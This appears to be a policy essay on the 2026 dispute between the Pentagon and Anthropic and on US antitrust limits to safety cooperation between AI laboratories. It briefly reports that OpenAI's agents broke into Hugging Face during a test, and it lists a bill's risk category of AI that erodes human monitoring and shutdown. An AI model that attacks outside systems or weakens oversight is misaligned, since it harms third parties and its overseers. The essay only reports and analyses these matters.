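US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

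In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

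The Pentagon replied that US law, not a private company, determines how the country defends itself, as The Standard's *Trump directs US agencies to toss Anthropics AI* reports. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The democratic argument for this is sound, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The practical argument rests on an account from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department telephoned for permission in real time. If his account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse, since a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

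Under either argument, the Pentagon needed only to buy from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that, and the lawsuits concern the further steps the Pentagon took.

### When the designation happened

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would label Anthropic a security risk and the second would rely on the claim that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

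Some sources date the designation to February and others to March because Hegseth announced it before he had made it:

- 27 February: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported it that evening as already made.
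- 2 March: Michael wrote a four-page memorandum giving the reasons.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- 4 March: Anthropic received his letter.
- 5 March: the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Legally, the designation dates from 3 March. The government had announced its conclusion before anyone wrote down the grounds for it, and that order of events later mattered in court. Michael was also still negotiating. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

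### What contractors may not do

Hegseth's post prohibited far more than the order now in force. In it, he told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that no statute gave him this power, and she has blocked the ban since 26 March.

The surviving order takes effect through FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the clause forbids a contractor to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The contractor may also have to find out where its government work uses Anthropic's products, report that use, and end it if the Pentagon says to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*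 (2026).

Suppose a company writes navigation software for the Navy and stock-control software for supermarkets. Under Hegseth's post, it could not have bought Claude for either purpose. Under the surviving order, its programmers may use Claude for the supermarket software but not for the Navy's. It is not yet clear whether its personnel department, which handles staff from both sides of the business, may use a payroll program that includes Claude. National Law Review suggests that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether because of this ambiguity. They would then be applying a rule more widely than the law requires, as the NeurIPS organisers did.

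### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two similar-looking statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, one in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
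| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force, request for rehearing pending |

Lin held that an American company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary intent on sabotage. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that § 4713 requires no bad motive. In his view, Anthropic did "manipulate" its product by training Claude to decline certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Her reading is more convincing because the majority's would cover many ordinary business practices. National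 Law Review points out that a software provider able to cut off a customer for not paying could also be a supply-chain risk.

The courts also disagreed about the technical danger. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that its two limits were purely contractual. By then the government had dropped its claim about a back door and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Katsas accepted that worry, writing that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin replied that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Tests can miss carefully hidden behaviour, so some risk remains. But the government had conceded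 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case relied on its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

The two rulings contradict each other on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she quoted Michael's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its speech. The sequence of events gives the D.C. Circuit some support. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. However, newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Amodei had discussed it with the New York Times on 12 February. The scale of the response is also difficult to explain as a reaction to a refused contract term. The Federal Housing Finance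 Agency, which had no part in the negotiations, stopped using Claude on the day of Trump's post.

The war with Iran also helped the government in court. It began within days of the designation, and the D.C. Circuit cited it on 8 April when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the court named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision.

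On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts usually refuse such requests, but this one has better prospects than most because a judge dissented and a court in California ruled the other way. Morse considers a rehearing likely and notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

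### Rivals and joint safety work

Hours after the designation was announced, OpenAI revealed a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain the deal, since a customer had dropped one supplier and another wanted the business. But the deal weakened Anthropic's position, because a buyer can easily avoid one company's safety limits when a competitor will sell without them. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", which probably made the two companies less willing to confide in each other.

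Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in Washington, acting in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations filed another. By 22 April, no competing laboratory had filed one there under its own name. The lack of such a filing is only weak evidence that the laboratories were indifferent, because a company with Pentagon contracts might agree with Anthropic but see a risk in saying so.

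The dispute put joint work on nuclear safeguards directly at risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment, and then worked with Anthropic on safeguards. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, so that any developer could build something similar with the NNSA. In early March 2026, the agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the feud would affect the nuclear partnership.

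The stop-work orders are documented in the California case, but Lin did not identify the projects they covered, so it is an inference that they halted the nuclear safeguards project. Her injunction of 26 March required the agencies to restore the earlier state of affairs, but it is unclear whether the joint work resumed. If it did not, other developers may have lost a chance to learn from it.

The commercial effects are better documented. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

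Other safety cooperation continued. In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and according to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Anthropic also began working with its competitors on the jailbreak severity scale while the § 4713 order was in force. That order does not restrict what laboratories tell one another. Hegseth's original ban, which Lin blocked within a month, might have restricted it, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell to the military and their lawyers would have had to decide whether a joint testing agreement was "commercial activity".

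The more lasting harm may be that developers become less candid about their safeguards. The D.C. Circuit counted past refusals by Claude in the Pentagon's favour. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic's email telling the Pentagon that the issue was almost resolved is now part of the government's record. The government would probably have known of the episode without the email. Even so, the ruling gives developers a reason to write less about what their models refuse to do, which is information that government testers need.

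Seventeen former national security officials went further in a brief of 20 October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody has yet identified a developer that removed a safeguard because of the ruling. Anthropic did loosen its safety policy at about the time of the dispute, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. But commercial competition is the more likely cause, because the revised policy depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

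### How far the parties are divided

Trump and Hegseth described Anthropic's limits in partisan terms. Hegseth mocked the company's "effective altruism", a movement concerned with doing the most good that has many followers in AI safety, and promised a "more patriotic" replacement. A memorandum section on responsible AI had already rejected "utopian idealism". Amodei also gave a partisan explanation, writing in his internal memo that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported regulation and had not supported Trump. After such exchanges, an official who works closely with Anthropic or an executive who praises its limits risks being seen as supporting the other political side.

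David Sacks's objection that licensing leads to regulatory capture gives Republicans a less personal reason for suspicion. Large laboratories can afford to comply with complicated rules that would ruin a small competitor, so their requests for regulation may be self-serving. Anthropic's conduct in February fits this explanation poorly, because it risked a large part of its government-related business to keep two restrictions. Its app did rise to the top of Apple's download chart, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that its valuation had since passed $900 billion, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on this when it refused to drop the restrictions. Its refusal also does not settle whether licensing would favour large companies, which depends on how the rules are written.

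The judges did not divide strictly by party. Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the D.C. Circuit majority, are Trump appointees, and Lin is a Biden appointee. But Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favour, was appointed by George H. W. Bush. The libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union both filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, so states may legislate on AI sooner than Congress does. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. The poll measured how much voters cared about these issues, but not whether Democrats and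 Republicans disagreed about them. It also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for local reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. The evidence for partisan division therefore comes mainly from what politicians do.

The parties are less divided in Congress than the language used in February suggests. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, lead the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus intends to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. Beyer has also outlined further legislation with Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The House leaders of both parties want restrictions on chip exports in the annual defence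 bill, which supports Abiri's view that the parties are closer on China than on safety rules.

The main evidence of cooperation between the parties is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote together. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill and considering whether to go ahead without Obernolte. Under her version, federal law would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Companies would have to report more safety incidents. They would also have to disclose any work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and submit that work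 to audits.

Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, though that does not mean he opposed them. If he drops out, a bill that would have required companies to share incident reports becomes a Democratic bill. Democrats could not pass it alone against determined resistance, because they lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and their majorities in both chambers fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

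Democrats also disagree among themselves, mostly about who should be in charge of AI policy in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader instead of choosing Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Among Republicans, Moran, Maloy and Obernolte have worked with Democrats on AI legislation, while their party's president attacked a safety-minded laboratory as left-wing. Companies are divided along different lines. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced similar worries about military use but made opposite decisions, and some OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court.

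Members of Congress have not yet divided along party lines over AI safety as a whole. They are further apart on whether federal rules should displace stricter state ones, and Anthropic has become a partisan symbol. The new majority could widen the gap. Democrats and allied groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need to plant forests for all the subpoenas. Hearings could expose failures that companies would rather hide. But a committee can also demand any incident report that a laboratory sends to a competitor, so company lawyers will advise caution about sharing them. The caucus will need the same companies to speak frankly in an emergency.

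### Commitments that outlast an administration

An AI company that expects the next government to abandon an agreement has reason to offer only what it can withdraw quickly. It may agree to a single test of a new model but hesitate to build secure facilities for government testers or commit to sharing its methods for years. Officials, in turn, cannot promise that their successors will protect what a company tells them in confidence.

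The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after the Biden administration issued it, so anyone who had prepared for its licences wasted the effort. The rule did not establish any cooperation, but a company deciding whether to invest in a joint testing programme faces the same risk of a reversal.

The Pentagon changed its position under the same president. It signed the $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, while the two limits were in force. Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered his department to insist on "any lawful use". A law or a fixed-term contract gives some protection against such reversals, though this one came during the agreement's two-year term.

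The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives future presidents a power they could use for other ends. Henderson warned that any contractor with lawful restrictions that the government dislikes could face the choice Anthropic faced. A Democratic administration could apply § 4713 to a company whose models decline tasks the government wants done, just as a Republican one has. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, stresses the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Congress could reduce that uncertainty by adding bad intent to the definition of supply-chain risk, but while Trump is president, Democrats would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

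## Safety talks between competing laboratories under US antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what two laboratories may agree to, even when they trust each other and have no dispute with the government. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on competing laboratories to slow the development of their most capable models together. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), alleging that they had agreed to do so. Laboratories had complained for years that fear of such lawsuits kept their researchers from talking to researchers at other laboratories. Current antitrust officials and some former ones mostly reply that the law already permits genuine safety work.

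### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight, which has analysed agreements to slow AI development, describes the two methods courts use to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

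Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market, rig bids or restrict output, are unlawful in themselves, or "per se". Once a court has put an agreement in this category, it does not ask whether the agreement did harm or whether the parties meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They examine what the agreement restrains, its history and the parties' reasons for it, and then weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

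Safety does not automatically count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not revisit that decision. Laboratories that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. They would have a stronger defence if they showed that their agreement improved a product or helped buyers compare products.

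Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own judgement does not break it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an agreement between companies. Customers can also sue for three times their losses, and states have their own antitrust laws.

### Four exchanges between two laboratories

An American laboratory that finds a jailbreak takes little legal risk if it sends the jailbreak's signature, a pattern that lets a filter recognise the attempt, to another American laboratory with a rival chatbot. The signature contains no information about prices, costs or plans, and the recipient is free to decide what to do with it. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, puts model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques in the same class as the technical warnings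 that cybersecurity companies already exchange. The risk grows if the message contains more than the recipient needs, such as a list of the customers who tried the jailbreak or a remark that the repair will delay a launch.

If two competing laboratories wrote a test for dangerous capabilities and ran it on each other's models, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but mostly ones already on public sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. A competitor would learn from an unreleased model's score how capable the next product is and roughly when to expect it. An outside body could limit what competitors learn about each other by running the test and keeping the detailed results to itself. Smaller companies could also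 object if governments or customers began to require models to pass a test that two large companies had designed around their own products.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. Felstead thinks that a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify. But Schnabel and Crane object in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that companies have to notify the government to get the full benefit, which suits a planned testing programme better than an urgent telephone call.

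The antitrust risk is much higher if the laboratories agree on a release threshold, under which neither will sell a model that scores above a set level until it has certain safeguards. Each would give up part of its freedom to decide what to sell and when. Their lawyers could call the threshold a product safety standard and ask a court to apply the rule of reason, while an opponent would say that two competitors had agreed to keep a product off the market. The 1984 research statute would not help, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. The companies would face much less legal risk if they published a common scale and each decided separately what to do about a high score.

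An agreement to slow training, for example by capping the computing power each laboratory uses, is the riskiest kind. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see it as a bare restriction on output, which a safety argument would be unlikely to save. That may be too confident, because courts usually condemn an agreement automatically only if long experience has shown that kind of agreement to be harmful, and they have no such experience with agreements to slow AI research. Even under the rule of reason, the laboratories would face the same problem as the engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself threatened public safety.

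Legal risk therefore rises as companies move from sharing information about a danger to agreeing on how they will behave. Such agreements may also do the most for safety. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful intervention available, whereas sharing a threat signature helps to close one vulnerability.

### From shared threat data to a shared pace

Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it is the main channel for technical exchanges. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up, according to Just Security. SpaceXAI's competitors have joined without being sued for it, so antitrust law does not explain its absence.

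The copying of models by Chinese companies is a better test of whether antitrust law stops laboratories from cooperating. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were doing this on an industrial scale, often by gaining access deceptively. The companies lose sales, and safety suffers too, because Chinese laboratories often publish the weights of the resulting models, which lets anyone download them and remove the safeguards.

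All the American laboratories would gain commercially from stopping this, and no single one of them can see the whole pattern. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed what they could usefully pool:

- signs that an account is suspicious;
- the network it connects from;
- how it behaves;
- hashed prompts, which are digital fingerprints that let two companies find out that they received the same question without showing each other the text.

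Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

Commercial rivalry cannot easily explain this silence, because the companies want the same thing here. Meserole's testimony is therefore some of the best evidence that the law deters cooperation, although the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption and may have other reasons for keeping customer data to themselves. His distinction between identifying copiers and countering them also makes legal sense, because suppliers that jointly refuse to serve a suspected copier may be organising a boycott, which is a classic antitrust offence.

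Meserole also testified that American models had once been 12–18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4–6 months. UK AISI found a similar trend in cyber capabilities, where the gap between closed models and downloadable ones fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. These figures don't measure how much of the narrowing came from copying and how much from the Chinese laboratories' own research.

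Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much a company can do without an agreement between competitors. Anthropic decided on its own to limit its Mythos models to selected defenders. Amazon, which also develops models, received access as a customer and did not promise to delay anything of its own. OpenAI also did not need a deal with Anthropic to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

If two laboratories have comparable models and only one limits access, copiers and attackers can use the other's. Schnabel and Crane argue that staged releases would delay Chinese copying only if the laboratories coordinated them, and that such coordination could look like an unlawful restriction on output. They see the same difficulty with government testing. Officials had reportedly considered asking for 90 days' access to new models instead of the 30 in the June executive order. Several companies might agree to the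 longer period, but only if their competitors did too.

In July 2026 the leading laboratories publicly acknowledged this pressure in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, a phrase repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The statement described a collective problem, for which Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed a solution. He argued for acting then mainly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July.

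Holland & Knight summarises his plan as three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory, as bank supervisors do in large banks, with access much like an employee's. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits that inspectors could verify. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which raises no antitrust issue.

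The agreement among laboratories in democracies raises the legal problem. For instance, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the kinds of training run and the use of AI to improve AI. He knew of the legal problem and asked the government to mediate or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

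### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They filed the case on 18 September in the federal district court for Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They say the coordination began with the July statement and mostly took place on 12 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers on almost the same ground in 1978.

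The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies govern its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to government from antitrust claims.

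The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not necessarily promise one another anything by publicly endorsing an essay. Courts have held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without evidence of a common commitment. OpenAI had also paused some training after the July attack, before Amodei published his proposal, so a slower release could have been its own decision. The subscribers would have to show that an agreement made their models improve more slowly than they otherwise would have. The plaintiffs could strengthen their case considerably by obtaining any private messages between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that contain dates or limits.

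No court had certified the class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI. The refusal does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything or whether such an agreement would be unlawful.

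Whatever the suit's merits, a public call for cooperation brought the companies into court within a week, and any notes their researchers take about later meetings could become evidence. But the complaint challenges a slowdown, so it gives lawyers little reason to forbid companies from exchanging jailbreak signatures, unless they do so in meetings where they also discuss the pace of development.

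### Do the laboratories need new rules?

From 2000 until December 2024, guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC described how the agencies would analyse collaborations between competitors and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other research groups urged them to cover AI safety, and in September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on the subject.

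Felstead wants clearer rules because uncertainty can deter a company from cooperating even where it would win in court. A lawsuit costs money and reputation, while the company gets only part of the benefit of a safer industry. He proposes several remedies:

- new guidelines with explicit protection for safety research;
- an exemption modelled on cybersecurity law;
- an amendment to the joint research statute that would permit output restrictions for a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.

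He does not want to exempt the laboratories from antitrust scrutiny, and he points out that parts of the AI industry are already highly concentrated.

Schnabel and Crane go further and argue that guidance alone is insufficient, because an agency can promise not to sue but cannot make that promise for customers or state governments. They wrote this before the subscribers sued in *Buist*, which is a good example of what they feared. They also consider the existing review procedures too slow, because the Justice Department often takes months to give an opinion on a proposed collaboration. They are advocates as well as analysts, since both worked on a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress.

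Ferguson distrusts the companies' motives. In September he said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His concern is real, because large laboratories could support rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow and then use an exemption to agree on when to release their own products. A laboratory that had fallen behind might especially want a pause. Ferguson's earlier dissent is compatible with this view, since guidelines leave the FTC free to act against a suspicious agreement, whereas an exemption would restrict it.

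Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argues that existing law covers dangerous or defective products and contains no exception for AI. On this reasoning, each laboratory must make its own product safe and does not need its competitors' permission. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division until December 2024, says legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern. The Mondaq analysis, which collects these statements, notes that private parties may still sue companies over measures the regulators accept.

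Khan and Kanter led the agencies when they withdrew the old guidelines. Company lawyers now have less official guidance, which makes it harder for them to share Khan and Kanter's confidence in existing law. The pair's view of how urgently the law needs changing is better supported. Anthropic and its competitors drafted their jailbreak severity scale under existing law, and the complaint that lawyers prevent such work comes largely from laboratory employees speaking off the record and from groups that want the law changed.

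OpenAI takes a position between Amodei's and the officials'. Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that laboratories could start work without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. This is clearly true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting independent evaluators, and probably true of sharing technical warnings. It does not answer Amodei's claim that companies need the government's help to coordinate a slowdown.

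Much of the disagreement disappears when the four exchanges are considered separately. Kanter and Woodward are probably right about jailbreak signatures and joint tests, and a statute confirming their view would change little except lawyers' advice. They have given laboratories no assurance about an agreement to slow training. Whether the law should permit such an agreement depends on how far one trusts competitors to use a delay only for safety.

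### The cybersecurity precedent

Cybersecurity companies once had the same complaint. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers were advising companies not to share information about cyber threats with competitors. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. They meant technical information, such as a malware signature, that helps a competitor defend itself without revealing what a company charges or plans to sell.

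Some companies still worried about private lawsuits after the statement, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under the Act, exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane concede that the Act may not have changed much about what was lawful, but they think it made the law far clearer. The Act came 20 months after the statement, a delay they consider too long for AI.

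Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers some exchanges between AI laboratories. The Act fits a jailbreak that steals a user's data, because that is an attack on an information system, but it is a poor fit for one that obtains instructions for a biological weapon, which may leave the laboratory's computers and data untouched. The danger in that case comes from the content of the model's answer, and Congress did not write the Act to prevent that kind of harm.

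The analogy with cybersecurity does not hold for agreements to delay AI models. Banks that exchange malware signatures are defending themselves against a third party and go on selling the same services, whereas laboratories that agree to a delay are restricting their own products. The success of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is therefore a good argument for protecting exchanges of technical warnings, but it gives little guidance on whether to protect a joint delay.

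Even the cybersecurity protection is temporary. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote a letter on 1 November asking for the ten-year extension in section 1706 of the House defence bill. They argued that defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly. It is hard for a company to build a permanent reporting channel when Congress renews the protection for only a few months at a time.

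### The Banks–Schiff bill

Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic one, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would extend the 2015 approach to AI. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers six kinds of risk:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
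2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious consequences for security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or switch it off.
5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
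6. AI is open to unauthorised access that could lead to one of these outcomes or that benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would create two exemptions. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith, without telling the government. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if they first sent the head of the antitrust division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The first exemption would protect sharing the jailbreak signature and probably the joint test, if they concerned a covered risk. The second could protect the release threshold and the agreement to slow training.

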